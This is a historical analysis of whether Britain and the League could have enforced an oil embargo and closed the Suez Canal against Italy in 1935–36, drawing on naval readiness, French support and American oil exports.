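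The British were sensible to move the fleet, though they probably overestimated the danger from Italian bombers. In July 1940, Italian aircraft attacked the Mediterranean Fleet repeatedly with large numbers of bombs and hit only one cruiser. The fleet by then had more anti-aircraft guns and some fighters of its own, but the result suggests that high-altitude level bombing, the usual Italian method, would have sunk few moving ships in 1935. Ships at anchor were easier targets, and the British had no combat experience from which to judge the risk.

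### Malta, the docks and the crews

The War Office reinforced Malta in September against a possible invasion. According to *The Royal Army Medical Corps and the Malta Garrison 1935*, an infantry brigade of three battalions landed on 28 September and stayed for nine months. Soldiers put barbed wire round the bays, and floating booms closed the two main harbours. More aircraft and anti-aircraft units also arrived. A landing force would have suffered heavy losses against these defences, but Grand Harbour was still unsafe for battleships because Sicilian airfields were so near.

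Losing the use of Malta mattered mainly because of its dry docks. A ship with a hole below the waterline has to enter a dry dock, where workers pump out the water to reach the hull. In April 1936 J. P. Crawford of the *Sydney Morning Herald* found every kind of support vessel at Alexandria but no dry docks for the fleet. Ships were leaving in rotation, evidently to use the docks at Malta, which they could do only in peacetime.

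In a war, a battleship torpedoed off Egypt could have been repaired only at Malta, where the dock would have been under air attack, or at Gibraltar, some 1,800 nautical miles from Alexandria. To reach Gibraltar it would have had to steam slowly through the narrow waters between Sicily and Tunisia, where Italian submarines and aircraft could wait for it. Even if the British won the battle, a moderately damaged ship could therefore have been out of action for months, or sunk on the way to repair.

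The navy was also short of trained men. Ships in reserve had only small maintenance crews, and to send them to sea the government would have had to call up reservists, a public step towards war that it was anxious to avoid. The Admiralty instead moved ships that already had full crews. *British Fleet*, a press report of April 1936, quoted an assessment that the Mediterranean force had reached the necessary strength only by drawing on the home, China and American stations, and even on the Australian and New Zealand navies. According to the same assessment, this fleet did more than anything else to keep the war from spreading. The assessment was apparently by Edward Altham, a retired captain who ran the Royal United Service Institution, a British body for the study of defence. *Britain's Fleet* (New Zealand Herald, 1936) gives a short account of his career.

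Many of these shortages predated the crisis. According to the summary of *The Mediterranean Fleet, 1930-1939*, a volume of naval documents, the navy lacked the money to make good its deficiencies during the depression, and the problem became critical in 1935. The government had also classed Italy as friendly when it drew up its first rearmament programme at the end of 1933, and ruled that nothing should be spent solely on defence against it. The Cabinet did not lift that ban until July 1937.

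### Chatfield in London and Fisher in the Mediterranean

Admiral Sir William Fisher, who commanded the Mediterranean Fleet, was more confident than his superiors in London. According to Defence-in-Depth, he expected to "blow the Italians out of the water with the ordinary Mediterranean Fleet". Andrew Cunningham, who commanded the fleet's destroyers and later became First Sea Lord, recalled in his memoirs that Fisher received a gloomy paper by the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three armed services, and signalled to the Admiralty that he disagreed with every word of it. Cunningham thought that simply closing the canal would have stopped Mussolini, and that the fleet did not fear the war that might follow.

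Fisher's requests were more cautious than his boast. He urged the Admiralty to send the entire Home Fleet to Malta, which would have put nearly all of Britain's available capital ships within easy range of aircraft based in Sicily. If he could win with his ordinary fleet, he presumably wanted the extra ships to deter Italy from fighting or to win faster with fewer losses. The Admiralty shared these aims, but it had to find the ships and would not empty home waters to provide them.

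The two men therefore differed less about the Italian navy than about what a victory would be worth. Fisher was responsible for one sea and one likely enemy, but Chatfield also had to think about the next war, and he knew that Britain could not quickly build or pay for replacements for any ships Fisher lost. Their positions probably shaped their advice as much as their temperaments did. A commander on the spot has good reason to sound ready, while a chief of staff who expects ministers to blame him for a disaster has reason to list everything that might go wrong.

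British confidence sometimes rested on prejudice rather than good evidence. The commander of the Home Fleet believed that a "strong beginning" would break the morale of a "Latin race", but the American naval attaché's favourable report from Taranto that winter did not support this. If the British admirals underrated the Italians' will to fight, the war would have been longer and more expensive than Fisher assumed, and Chatfield's caution would look wiser.

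### Japan, Germany and fifteen capital ships

The Admiralty's war plans assumed that Italy would be friendly. If Japan attacked, Britain would send its main fleet to Singapore, where it was building a large base that would not be ready until 1938. According to Réti, the ships needed 28 days to get there from England through Suez, and more than 45 if the Mediterranean was closed. The plans also relied on leaving the Mediterranean almost empty of British warships while the fleet was in the East, so a hostile Italy would upset them even without sinking any ships.

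The problem shows up clearly in a count of capital ships in the autumn of 1935:

- **On the navy's list:** 15.
- **In dockyard hands for long refits or rebuilding:** four (*Warspite*, *Malaya*, *Royal Oak* and *Repulse*).
- **Ready or nearly ready:** 11.
- **In the Mediterranean:** eight on Réti's figures, leaving three for home waters.
- **Needed to match Japan:** nine, the number the naval treaties allowed the Japanese.

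With all 15 ships in service, Britain could send nine to match the Japanese and keep six for Europe. If Italy sank two of those six and put two more in dock for a year, Britain would have two left to face Germany and whatever remained of the Italian fleet. Vansittart, who generally wanted to be firm with aggressors, wrote that "we now have no naval margin at all" and that losing even one or two ships would be very serious. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which brought ministers and service chiefs together, warned that losses against Italy might leave the fleet too weak for a time to meet its worldwide responsibilities.

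The weakness could have lasted for several years. The naval treaties generally barred new battleships until the end of 1936, but they allowed lost ships to be replaced. The *King George V*, the first battleship Britain began after the ban, took almost four years to complete and entered service at the end of 1940. A battleship lost in December 1935 would therefore probably not have been replaced until 1939 or later.

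This was the navy's best argument, but the count overstates the immediate danger. In late 1935 Germany had two modern armoured ships with 11-inch guns, later known as pocket battleships, and a third almost ready, but no modern full-sized battleship. Britain's two most powerful battleships, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, belonged to the Home Fleet. The ships at Alexandria were also closer to Singapore than they would have been in England, so as long as they stayed afloat the deployment did not weaken Britain much against Japan. The greater danger was heavy losses in 1935 followed by a crisis with Germany or Japan in about 1938.

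Before the Ethiopian war ended, the Chiefs of Staff warned the government that Germany, Japan and Italy might all be hostile at the same time. They said, and the Cabinet agreed, that Britain could not prepare for war with Italy as well as the other two, so it needed allies, above all France, and should restore good relations with Italy.

When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, the service chiefs asked to end the demonstration against Italy and bring ships home. Réti describes the North Sea as unprotected then, which is an exaggeration given how small the German navy was. But the request shows that the chiefs would give up pressure on Italy first, having treated it as something Britain could keep up only while Germany stayed quiet.

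### What France could add

France could have reduced Britain's losses in a war with Italy in several ways. Its main naval base was at Toulon, on its southern coast, and it had others at Bizerta in Tunisia and Oran in Algeria. Toulon and Bizerta had dry docks for large ships, and Bizerta was close to the narrows where a damaged British battleship would have been in most danger. With these ports open to it, the British fleet would not have had to rely on Malta alone for repairs between Alexandria and Gibraltar.

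The French navy had nine capital ships. Several were old, and France kept some on the Atlantic coast, but even part of this force could have watched the western Mediterranean and freed British ships for other work. Together, the French and British fleets would have outnumbered the Italian fleet in every class except possibly destroyers, which Italy could concentrate more easily.

Air bases in France mattered even more. British bombers could not usefully attack Italy from England, and those in Egypt could barely reach the Libyan airfields. Aircraft based in southern France could reach Turin, Milan and Genoa, where Italy had much of its industry. Italy would then have had to keep many of its fighters and bombers in the north. If France stayed out, Italy could send them to Sicily and Libya to use against the British fleet.

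Doing all this would have made France itself a target. Toulon, Marseille and the cities of Tunisia lay within range of Italian bombers. French plans for a war with Germany also relied on bringing troops from North Africa across the western Mediterranean, a route that a hostile Italy could threaten. French ministers would have taken these risks to help Britain in a dispute that many of their voters did not think concerned France.

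French newspapers reflected this reluctance in September, when the *Hood* and the *Renown* reached Gibraltar. Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Moves* (1935) reported that the *Journal des Débats* wanted France to have nothing to do with military sanctions and to stay neutral if it could not prevent a war. *Le Temps*, which was close to the French Foreign Ministry, called the British naval movements deplorable and embarrassing to the negotiations, but admitted that threatening Italian language had forced Britain to act.

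### The French agreements with Italy

France had just arranged its defences on the assumption that Italy was an ally. Laval and Mussolini signed agreements in Rome on 7 January 1935 that settled colonial disputes and provided for consultation if Germany threatened Austria. According to an American telegram published by the US State Department, Laval's chief condition for friendship was that Italy abandon Germany and help France prevent the legalisation of German rearmament. He also told Mussolini that a naval race between their countries was futile when both badly needed to strengthen their armies over the next four years.

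Germany announced conscription in March, and French and Italian officers turned the political understanding into military plans. The French air minister, General Victor Denain, signed an agreement on air co-operation with his Italian counterpart, General Giuseppe Valle, in May. In late June General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the French army, signed a secret agreement with Badoglio. If Germany attacked, an Italian corps was to join the French near Belfort, close to the German frontier, and a French corps was to fight beside the Italians in north-eastern Italy.

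Laval's agreement with Italy helped France most by reducing the number of troops it needed facing Italy. On 4 July the Paris correspondent of *The Times* reported that the agreement allowed the two general staffs to reduce the garrisons on their common frontier. He therefore thought Britain unlikely to get much French help in defending the Covenant, according to *No French Support?*. The withdrawal freed 200,000 French soldiers, equivalent to about a dozen divisions at war strength, whom France could move from the Alps towards Germany. France could also keep fewer troops in Tunisia, opposite Libya.

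Laval's difficulty centred on those divisions. If France had joined a war against Italy, it would have had to send many of them back to the Alps and give up the two corps agreements. The French army would then have been worse off on the Rhine than before 1935, and would have faced a larger German army. The British also worried about Germany, but they would have lost ships in a naval war with Italy, while the French would have put the defence of their own land frontier at risk.

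French leaders tried to keep both Britain and Italy as partners. Palayret (2004), in *L'Alliance impossible*, writes that France tried in vain to avoid repudiating the secret agreement of June 1935 while tying its strategic fate to Britain's. He traces the Hoare–Laval plan to this wish for a compromise. In his earlier doctoral thesis, he called French policy a policy of the tightrope between Rome and London. The French general staff's best plan against Germany since the First World War depended on an Italian army that was now on its way to Ethiopia. Even without a quarrel over sanctions, Badoglio could hardly have sent a full-strength corps to Belfort that winter.

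### The staff talks, October 1935 to January 1936

Britain first asked France for a political promise to help if Italy attacked British forces because of measures taken under the Covenant. Laval hesitated until the delay alarmed some of his ministers and irritated the British. He accepted the obligation on 18 October, four days before the British government gave the Commons its assurance of League support.

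French newspapers expected Britain to reduce its fleet in return, and Mussolini to take reinforcements out of Libya. In early November, according to *British Conversation*, the *Daily Mail* heard that British ministers had discussed withdrawing two battleships and other vessels if Mussolini made a concession. The navy reduced its forces only slowly, because the Admiralty still believed that overwhelming strength was the most economical way to avoid losses.

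Laval's promise did not cover what French forces would do on the first day of a war. British and French naval officers discussed this in London at the end of October, and army and air officers met in Paris in December, around the time that Hoare and Laval were drafting their plan. The British most wanted the use of French ports and docks, and French air power near the Italian frontier. They made some progress on harbours. The British official history mentions "a few promises" of facilities for the fleet, and says that otherwise the other nations stood aside and waited.

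The French army and air force were harder to bring in quickly. France kept only part of its army at full strength in peacetime and could not attack in force until it had called up its reservists. In 1939 it promised Poland that its main forces would go into action from the fifteenth day after mobilisation began. If France needed about as long in 1935, Italy would have had about two weeks to bomb the British fleet before it faced a serious land attack in the Alps. French aircraft could have acted sooner, but the government was unlikely to risk provoking Italian raids while its reservists were still reporting for duty.

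France could have shortened the gap by mobilising before an embargo took effect. That would have been expensive, would have alarmed voters a few months before an election, and might have persuaded Mussolini that an attack was coming. British commanders in the Mediterranean were warned that if Italy struck first, they might have to do most of the fighting for some time.

The talks continued in January, and by then Greece, Turkey and Yugoslavia had also promised to support Britain if Italy attacked it over sanctions. They could offer harbours much nearer to Alexandria than the French ones, but their navies were small and they were exposed to Italian attack themselves. When Mander later asked in the Commons about the plans made by the Mediterranean staffs, Eden replied that the plans still existed and that no more talks were in prospect (Hansard, *Staff conversations*). In May 1936 Cranborne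 said that the talks had achieved their aim of safeguarding collective security in the Mediterranean. Mander wanted it made clear this time that the navy, "if attacked, will shoot" (Hansard).

Cranborne's claim holds if the aim was to deter a sudden Italian attack, since none came. But the talks gave Britain little lasting access to French bases. Time magazine reported in 1937 that Britain had been looking for a reason to use French bases since Italian air power drove its best warships from Malta. In 1939 Britain and France finally agreed to divide the whole Mediterranean, with Britain taking the eastern half and France the western.

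### How much was unreadiness

Some of the navy's unreadiness in the autumn of 1935 was real. The Cabinet could not have filled the ammunition stores or given Alexandria a dock for battleships at once, and the army could not have defended forward airfields properly without the railway to Matruh. If Mussolini had attacked in October, British sailors would have died because of these shortages, and ministers were right to take them seriously.

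But the shortages affected Britain's likely losses in a war much more than its chances of winning. With eight capital ships against two, and control of both ends of the Mediterranean, Britain could have closed the canal and kept it closed. No one in the Admiralty seems to have argued otherwise. When service chiefs said that the fleet was not ready, they meant that it could not win without losses they considered unacceptable, and how much loss they would accept depended on what Britain stood to gain. Chatfield would hardly have given up one battleship for Ethiopia alone. Losing two might have been justified to show Germany that the League could stop an aggressor, but that was a political judgement that naval expertise could not settle.

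The comparison with 1940 helps the case for taking the risk in 1935. When Mussolini entered the Second World War, Germany was his ally, and within two weeks Britain had lost France as its own. By that autumn Italy had six battleships in service, two of them new and more powerful than any it had in 1935. The British already knew in 1935 that Italy was rebuilding two old battleships and building two new ones, so they had good reason to think a naval war with Italy would become harder if they waited, though they still hoped never to fight one.

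Chatfield also had reason to fear that losses in the Mediterranean could leave the Far East exposed. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse* off Malaya, and nine days later Italian divers crippled the battleships *Queen Elizabeth* and *Valiant* in Alexandria harbour in one night. Britain then had no strong fleet left to send east. But by that time Italy was already an enemy, despite Britain's efforts since 1935 to avoid making it one.

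More French help would have changed this calculation more than anything the Admiralty could do in a few months. Docks at Bizerta and Toulon would have saved some damaged ships, and French bombers near the Alps would have kept Italian bombers away from Alexandria. Laval's slow answer in October and the limited arrangements that followed therefore made the British more cautious about oil as well as the canal. But the British did not press him very hard. Before asking for his help, they had already agreed with him not to close the canal, the measure for which they would have needed that help most.

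## Whether American oil would have filled the gap

Opponents of an oil embargo could accept that Britain would win a naval war with Italy and still doubt that an embargo was worth the risk of one. The United States was outside the League, had more oil to sell than Italy could use, and had no law to stop its companies from selling it. These critics argued that if League members stopped exporting oil to Italy, they would lose their customers there and perhaps provoke Mussolini, while American companies supplied him instead.

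The League's oil experts agreed in February 1936 that the United States could meet the whole Italian demand. But they also found that an embargo would work if American companies merely cut their sales to Italy back to pre-1935 levels. It was uncertain whether the companies would do this, although Roosevelt's government had been asking them to hold back since October.

### The Neutrality Act and the moral embargo

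Roosevelt signed the Neutrality Act on 31 August 1935. Congress wanted to keep the United States out of another European war, and many Americans believed that bankers and arms makers had drawn it into the last one. Once the president declared that two foreign countries were at war, he had to ban exports of arms, ammunition and "implements of war" to both, whichever had started the war. The Act did not cover raw materials or fuel. Hull later said he had been under heavy pressure in October to add the main war materials to the ban, but the government limited it to weapons.

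For everything else Roosevelt relied on persuasion. On 5 October he warned Americans that they would trade with either side at their own risk. On 30 October, in *Statement Against Profiteering in Italian-Ethiopian War* (Roosevelt, 1935), he added that he did not believe Americans wanted "abnormally increased profits" from selling materials that would prolong the fighting. He said the government was monitoring all shipments to both countries.

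On 15 November, nine days after the Committee of Eighteen approved an oil embargo in principle, Hull listed oil, copper, trucks, tractors, scrap iron and scrap steel as essential war materials (US State Department, *Statement by the Secretary of State*, 1935). Exports of these goods had risen considerably, and he called the trade "directly contrary to the policy of this Government". The Commerce Department would soon have full lists to compare with the previous year's.

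These appeals became known as the moral embargo, and exporters could legally ignore them. Roosevelt and Hull objected mainly to the increase in trade, so a company that sold Italy its usual amount had little reason to fear their disapproval.

The Italian government still took the appeals seriously enough to protest. On 22 November its ambassador, Augusto Rosso, read Hull a typed statement, which Hull copied into the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State Regarding a Conversation* (1935). Rosso complained that the policy applied to both sides in theory but restricted only Italy in practice. He also cited an 1871 treaty in which Italy and the United States promised each other "complete freedom of commerce and navigation". If the Americans limited their exports, he said, this would amount to a sanction and an unfriendly act.

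In a long reply, Hull said that no country gave up its right to stay neutral by signing an ordinary commercial treaty. He asked whether Italy had complained to Germany, which had stopped more of its trade with the two sides. Rosso did not know. Hull reminded him that Italy had not repaid its world war debts. He also predicted that if Americans learned that exporters were shipping abnormal amounts of war materials with the government's silent consent, Congress would meet and cut off all dealings with both countries.

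Rosso was right about the practical effect, since Ethiopia had few engines and little money to buy oil. His legal point was weak against an appeal to exporters, but it would carry more weight against a compulsory limit, which Roosevelt's government requested from Congress six weeks later.

### What American companies sold to Italy

Hansard lists American exports of crude oil and liquid oil products to Italy and its African colonies, in barrels, for the last five months of 1934 and of 1935.

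| Month | To Italy, 1934 | To Italy, 1935 | To Italian Africa, 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 54,471 | 249,944 | 15,143 |
| September | 102,442 | 169,236 | 48 |
| October | 21,486 | 501,776 | 25,777 |
| November | 94,018 | 596,772 | 111,246 |
| December | 75,674 | 990,485 | 69,429 |
| Total | 348,091 | 2,508,213 | 221,643 |

American oil exports to Italy rose sevenfold between autumn 1934 and autumn 1935. In December 1935, American companies sent Italy about 140,000 tons, almost half of what it used in an average month. In November they shipped about 15,000 tons to Italian Africa, at least half of what the League's experts thought the armies there used in a month. The colonies had taken only 44 barrels, or about six tons, from the United States in autumn 1934.

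Hull's appeal of 15 November did not stop the trade, and shipments rose by two-thirds in December. Some of these cargoes must have come from contracts signed earlier, and Italy had good reason to buy quickly while the League was discussing an embargo. But exporters who could increase their sales this fast against their own government's wishes would probably have sold even more if League members had stopped supplying Italy.

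The increase did not last. According to Hansard (1936), American companies sent Italy only 170,655 barrels in March 1936, about a sixth of the December figure. They sent about equal amounts of crude oil and petrol, a little lubricating oil and no fuel oil. The total was a little over 20,000 tons, not far from the normal level. The moral embargo may have had some effect by then, but there are simpler explanations. Italy was short of gold, its storage tanks may have been nearly full, and it had less reason to hoard once the League seemed unlikely to act. American companies could expand their sales quickly, as they did in December, but that does not prove they could have kept up the December rate for months.

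### Geneva waits for Washington

The Committee of Eighteen had attached conditions to its embargo that only countries outside the League could satisfy, so its members looked to Washington for a sign. Hull did not want to give one. He told Rosso on 22 November that the United States had no agreement with Geneva, London or Paris, and that all three had learned of each American step from the newspapers. He also said that when he named oil a week earlier, he had not known what the League would do about it.

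Shortly afterwards Rosso came back with a report from Geneva that Joseph Avenol, the League's secretary-general, had supposedly said a failure to act on oil would displease the Americans. Hull recorded in the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* that he interrupted Rosso with "This is all bosh". He said that American representatives abroad had orders to suppress such rumours, and that he had "personally and officially and selfishly" every motive to avoid an understanding with the League. By acting separately, the government satisfied both the peace movement and its bitterest critics, and avoided another quarrel like the one over League membership in 1920.

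Hull was also answering American newspapers that said the government had "gotten out on a limb" over oil. The government had condemned the growing trade on 15 November, and the League had then put off its meeting of 28 November. If Hull went further, he would be enforcing a sanction that the League had not imposed. At Geneva, Coulondre and others thought that if League members imposed the sanction first, American companies could defeat it. Each side therefore had a sensible reason to wait for the other, and Italy benefited from the delay.

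The arms embargo in the 1935 Act was due to expire at the end of February 1936. In January, Roosevelt's government sought a new law that would also let the president limit exports of war materials such as oil to their normal level, a power he did not yet have. Like the embargo, the limit would apply to both sides. It would have suited the League very well without requiring the United States to join a sanction.

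Senator Hiram Johnson of California and others opposed the bill in defence of the old right of neutrals to trade with countries at war. Isolationists disliked giving the president discretion that he might use to help one side, and many Italian-Americans saw the limit as a League sanction under another name. On 10 January the Senate Foreign Relations Committee began secret hearings. Three days later Long cabled from Rome that the Italian Foreign Office's spokesman was already satisfied. "For the moment there is no further talk of limitation", the spokesman had written, adding that it remained to be seen whether the League would reflect this negative attitude or try to act alone. The committee had not yet amended the bill, but the spokesman had judged the mood in Washington correctly.

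The Senate committee dropped the limit in February and chose to extend the old Act, with no mention of oil, according to Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions*. Congress extended it with a few amendments. In the same week the League's experts reported that an embargo needed American restraint. The press quoted an American comment that this "merely passes the buck back to America".

According to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*, Ethiopia's fate was clear once the Senate refused authority for an oil embargo. But the bill would only have limited American exports to the normal level, although the experts thought that would have been enough for a League embargo to work. Congress also didn't drop the bill until February, three months after the Committee of Eighteen had accepted an embargo in principle. If League members had started one in November or December, senators would have considered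 the bill while American companies were visibly profiting from other countries' sacrifice.

It is hard to know which way this would have pushed them. Hull expected public anger at the exporters, and Papers Past's *League's Problem* reported that the *Daily Herald*, Britain's Labour newspaper, wanted the League to act first to win American co-operation. Ristuccia believes Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to join, though he calls this a personal opinion that needs more research. But senators who feared entanglement with the League would have had even more reason to vote against a limit that completed a League embargo. The political conditions for American restraint were probably best in late November, after Hull's appeal and before the Hoare–Laval plan made Britain and France look ready to reward Italy.

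### The experts' report

The experts met at Geneva from 3 to 12 February 1936 under a Mexican chairman, Gómez. Britain, France, Iran, Iraq, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Peru, Romania, Sweden and the Soviet Union each sent at least one. Their report, as printed by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, considered only whether an embargo could keep Italy from meeting all or most of its oil needs, and left out the embargo's financial effects.

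Italy bought an average of about 2.5 million tons of oil a year between 1932 and 1934. More than 1.75 million tons of this was fuel oil, the heavy oil that ships and furnaces burn. Consumption had been growing by about 13 per cent a year. The experts added another year's growth and an allowance for the war to reach their estimate of 3.5 million tons for 1935, or about 290,000 a month.

They estimated that Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tons in stock at the end of 1935, assuming it had held its usual six weeks' to two months' supply a year earlier. They allowed for perhaps 50,000 tons more in January and half a month's supply at sea, so they expected even a universal embargo to take more than three months to work fully.

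The figures were rough. On 8 February, four days before the report came out, Gilbert cabled earlier estimates that Gómez had given him. They put Italy's annual needs at 2 to 2.5 million tons and its stocks at 500,000, which the experts then regarded as the limit of its storage. The report raised both figures, so the estimate of how long the stocks would last hardly changed. Rome disputed the final figures too, saying that the experts had exaggerated consumption in East Africa and that its forces had enough oil to finish the campaign, according to Papers Past.

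All the main oil-exporting countries except the United States belonged to the Co-ordination Committee or were territories of its members. The experts calculated that American companies had supplied 6.6 per cent of Italy's oil from 1931 to 1934. They had supplied nearly half of its lubricating oil, roughly a fifth of its crude, 9.4 per cent of its petrol and 5.2 per cent of its kerosene. Fuel oil made up some 70 per cent of Italy's supply, so the American share of it can have been only about 3 or 4 per cent.

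Oil could also have reached Italy from Venezuela. It was one of the two largest exporters and a League member, but it sent only an observer to the meeting and had not put the October trade sanctions into force. Gilbert reported that its representative had a reference to this removed from the draft. About 80 per cent of Venezuelan production was refined in the Netherlands West Indies before reaching other countries, so the Dutch could have stopped most of it. But the experts saw no technical reason why Venezuela could not send crude oil directly to Italy for refining, so even a League embargo depended on Venezuela's cooperation, which its government had not promised.

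Tankers mattered because the Gulf of Mexico was several times as far from Italy as Romania's Black Sea ports. A ship making the longer voyage could deliver much less oil in a year. The experts thought that Italy's own fleet could bring 1.75 to 2 million tons a year from the Gulf, half or a little more of what it used. It would have needed over 225,000 gross tons of foreign tankers for the rest. (Gross tonnage measures the volume of a ship, not the weight of its cargo.)

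If League members refused to let their tankers sail to Italy, the remaining tankers were mainly American and German. Germany had about 90,000 gross tons suitable for Atlantic voyages. The United States had 300,000 to 500,000 outside its coastal trade, depending on the season. The owners of these ships could send them to Italy and charter League members' tankers to replace them elsewhere. Half of the 340,000 gross tons idle worldwide could also return to service, and shipyards were building another 435,000. The experts concluded that League members acting alone could make transport harder and more expensive for Italy but could not stop it.

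An earlier leak made Italy's position look even stronger. Papers Past's *The Oil Sanctions* carried a report from Geneva on 7 February that Italy had ample tankers to bring all its oil from the United States. The reported capacity was the same 1.75 to 2 million tons, but the newspapers compared it with a much lower estimate of Italy's needs.

Substitutes would not have helped Italy much. Italy already mixed alcohol and benzol, a liquid made from coal, into its petrol, and the experts thought more of both might save 100,000 tons of petrol a year, or less if explosives factories needed them. Vegetable and animal oils could replace some lubricants. Almost nothing could replace diesel and fuel oil, although some users might switch to coal if Italy could import more. The experts advised governments to include alcohol and benzol in any embargo and to watch for indirect shipments, especially through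 free ports.

They concluded that an embargo would be effective if the United States either stopped its oil exports to Italy or returned them to the normal level, and that it would make little difference which. Otherwise, they thought, an embargo would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to buy.

Contemporaries drew opposite lessons from this. The Pahiatua Herald's *Italy's Oil Stocks* (1936), under the heading "Embargo will be effective", argued that merely restricting so small an American share would be enough. The Spectator's *The Oil Sanctions Report* predicted that American restraint would gravely hamper Italy's war and that, even without it, an embargo would add to the pressure of the existing sanctions. Italian military experts at Geneva said that the prospects of an embargo had "entirely vanished". Both sides could cite the same two conclusions, depending on what they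 expected Washington to do.

Gómez had wanted an embargo. He told Gilbert that the British had urged him to promote one and had suggested him as chairman. He now felt "let down", he said, because the British read the figures as proof that an embargo was impracticable. He was plainly annoyed, so his account may be one-sided. But the experts had identified the American policy that would make an embargo work, and had not called one impracticable.

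### Where a shortage would have been felt

American companies normally supplied 6.6 per cent of the 2.5 million tons of oil that Italy bought in an average year, or about 14,000 tons a month. Even at Italy's much higher 1935 consumption of about 290,000 tons a month, that share would have come to only 19,000 tons. If American companies had kept to it, Italy would have had to do without more than nine-tenths of its usual oil once its stocks ran out.

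To fill that gap, American companies would have had to double their December shipments and sustain them. December's 140,000 tons was already close to the most the Italian tanker fleet could have carried from the Gulf in a month. The United States had enough oil and probably enough ships to carry the rest, but Italy would have had to attract those ships quickly and pay for everything from its shrinking reserves, a cost the experts did not count.

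The army in East Africa was much better protected than the country as a whole. If the government had reserved all 750,000 tons of stocks for the army, they would have lasted 30 months at 25,000 tons a month, the midpoint of the experts' range of 20,000 to 30,000. The experts' full range of figures gives 23 to 40 months. Normal American exports alone would nearly have supplied the front at the lower estimate.

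But this calculation assumes that one kind of oil could replace another. Lorries and aircraft needed petrol, while most Italian purchases were fuel oil. *The Oil Sanctions* puts petrol at only about 15 per cent of Italy's oil needs. If stocks held the same share, they included perhaps 110,000 tons of petrol. That would have lasted only four or five months if the front used nothing but petrol, even with no private motoring at home. It would have lasted longer in practice, because some of the army's oil must have been diesel and lubricants, and Italy could have added alcohol or refined more crude. An embargo that began in early December would still probably not have stopped Badoglio's offensives in February and March, but it might have made his staff ration lorries and aircraft by the spring.

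The greatest shortage would have been in Italy itself. In an Italian industrial census of 1937–38, which Ristuccia used, transport and communications accounted for three-quarters of the petrol industry consumed and two-thirds of its other liquid fuels. Shipping, road haulage and buses would have suffered first, followed by factories that burned fuel oil. The navy also depended on fuel oil, so a long embargo would have made it harder for Italy to fight a war with Britain.

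The experts' import figures did not include the oil that Italian ships bought in foreign ports. Unless League members also refused to refuel them there, for instance on the way through the canal, ships could have kept supplying the army despite an embargo on oil shipments to Italy.

Mussolini would therefore have had to decide whether to continue a war his army could still fight while transport and industry at home declined. Governments have survived severe wartime rationing, and his regime could suppress complaints. But it would have faced this shortage for a colonial war that it might have had to end by negotiation anyway.

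### Ristuccia's two estimates

In a working paper issued in March 1997, Ristuccia tried to measure the effect of an embargo using Italian economic statistics. The paper covers coal and crude oil but not refined products. He estimated how Italian demand for crude had varied with industrial output, wages, import prices, the capital stock and the season from 1930 to 1935. He then used this to predict industry's need for crude under an embargo beginning in November 1935. He assumed about two months' stocks, so that shortages would begin in March.

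The result depended on what "normal" American exports meant:

- **The highest month before the sanctions, 11,415 tons:** American crude would have covered 72 per cent of Italian demand from March to June 1936, and industrial production would have fallen by 28 per cent.
- **The same supply, with the government doubling the price of oil relative to wages from November:** industry would have used less oil and roughly maintained its production.
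- **The average month from January 1930 to October 1935, about 2,000 tons:** production would have fallen by 80 per cent in March, which Ristuccia describes as a complete stop.

He concluded that the League would have failed alone and that the outcome depended entirely on the United States. American officials could have kept their promise using either of two measures of normal exports. One would have left Italian industry nearly unharmed, while the other would have wrecked it.

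The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model predicts demand for 8,400 tons of crude in April, 31,656 in May and none in June, and demand in a real economy would not swing like that. Crude was also a small part of the oil Italy bought. Customs officials recorded imports of 220,000 tons in 1935, about 6 per cent of all Italian oil purchases, though they missed the crude that went to refineries in the free ports of Fiume and Trieste. A shortage of crude at refineries would not have closed a factory that burned imported fuel oil. The working paper is more useful for showing how vague "normal" was than for predicting the collapse of Italian industry.

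Ristuccia's published article, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), added refined products to the analysis and reached a more favourable conclusion about an embargo's chances. He found that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that included fuel oil and residuals, the heavy oil left after refining, which some Italian plants broke down into lighter products. He concluded that the League could have succeeded even if the United States had only held its exports of each product to peacetime levels.

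The two conclusions differ mainly because they concern different goods. Italy used a little crude, and American companies had supplied much of it in some months and none in others, so almost any level of American supply could count as normal. Italy used a great deal of fuel oil and residual oil, most of which came from elsewhere. According to the working paper, in the year to June 1935 the American share never exceeded 9 per cent of Italy's residual oil or 19 per cent of its fuel oil in any month. Even if normal had been defined generously, American supplies at that level would have left Italy very short of both.

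The limit also had to apply to each product. If the Americans had limited only their total exports, companies could have sold Italy less lubricating oil and more of whatever it needed most. With separate limits, Italy would have kept much of its lubricant supply but could not have replaced its fuel oil.

The article supports the experts' view that an embargo would work with modest American restraint, but it does not show that the League could have managed without that restraint. Ristuccia did find that Italy could have survived a coal embargo, because Germany, like the United States, was outside the League and would have kept selling. He estimated Italian demand from November 1935 to June 1936 at 11 million tons. Germany supplied 4.7 million tons in those months, and railway stocks and Italian mines could have provided 3.9 million more. The government could have closed most of the remaining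 gap by cutting heating and construction. Mussolini had already ordered a halt to new building in August 1935, before any sanctions.

### What the oil companies told Rome

According to Guarneri's memoirs, the large oil companies' promise to keep supplying Italy under a League embargo included normal payment terms. If this was true, Italy would not have needed new suppliers and could have kept its usual credit with the old ones.

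Ristuccia, who quotes the passage, thinks Guarneri may have been too optimistic about the payment terms. Oil prices in Italy had risen sharply that autumn, and companies would have wanted more for deliveries that carried a new risk. He thinks the higher prices would have been temporary, since they would have attracted more American companies until competition brought prices down. Prices in fact stayed high until the summer of 1936. He attributes this partly to the Italian government, which had made oil imports a state monopoly in October and kept oil expensive to save gold.

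Some of the assurances were also more reliable than others. Standard Oil of New Jersey, an American company with a large business in Italy, could legally have kept such a promise, though against Hull's wishes. Royal Dutch Shell was another major supplier. Its British and Dutch parent companies would have had to obey the laws of two League members, although it also produced oil in the United States and might have tried to supply Italy from there. Guarneri does not name the companies in the passage Ristuccia quotes, so it is unclear how much of Italy's oil came from firms free to ignore the League.

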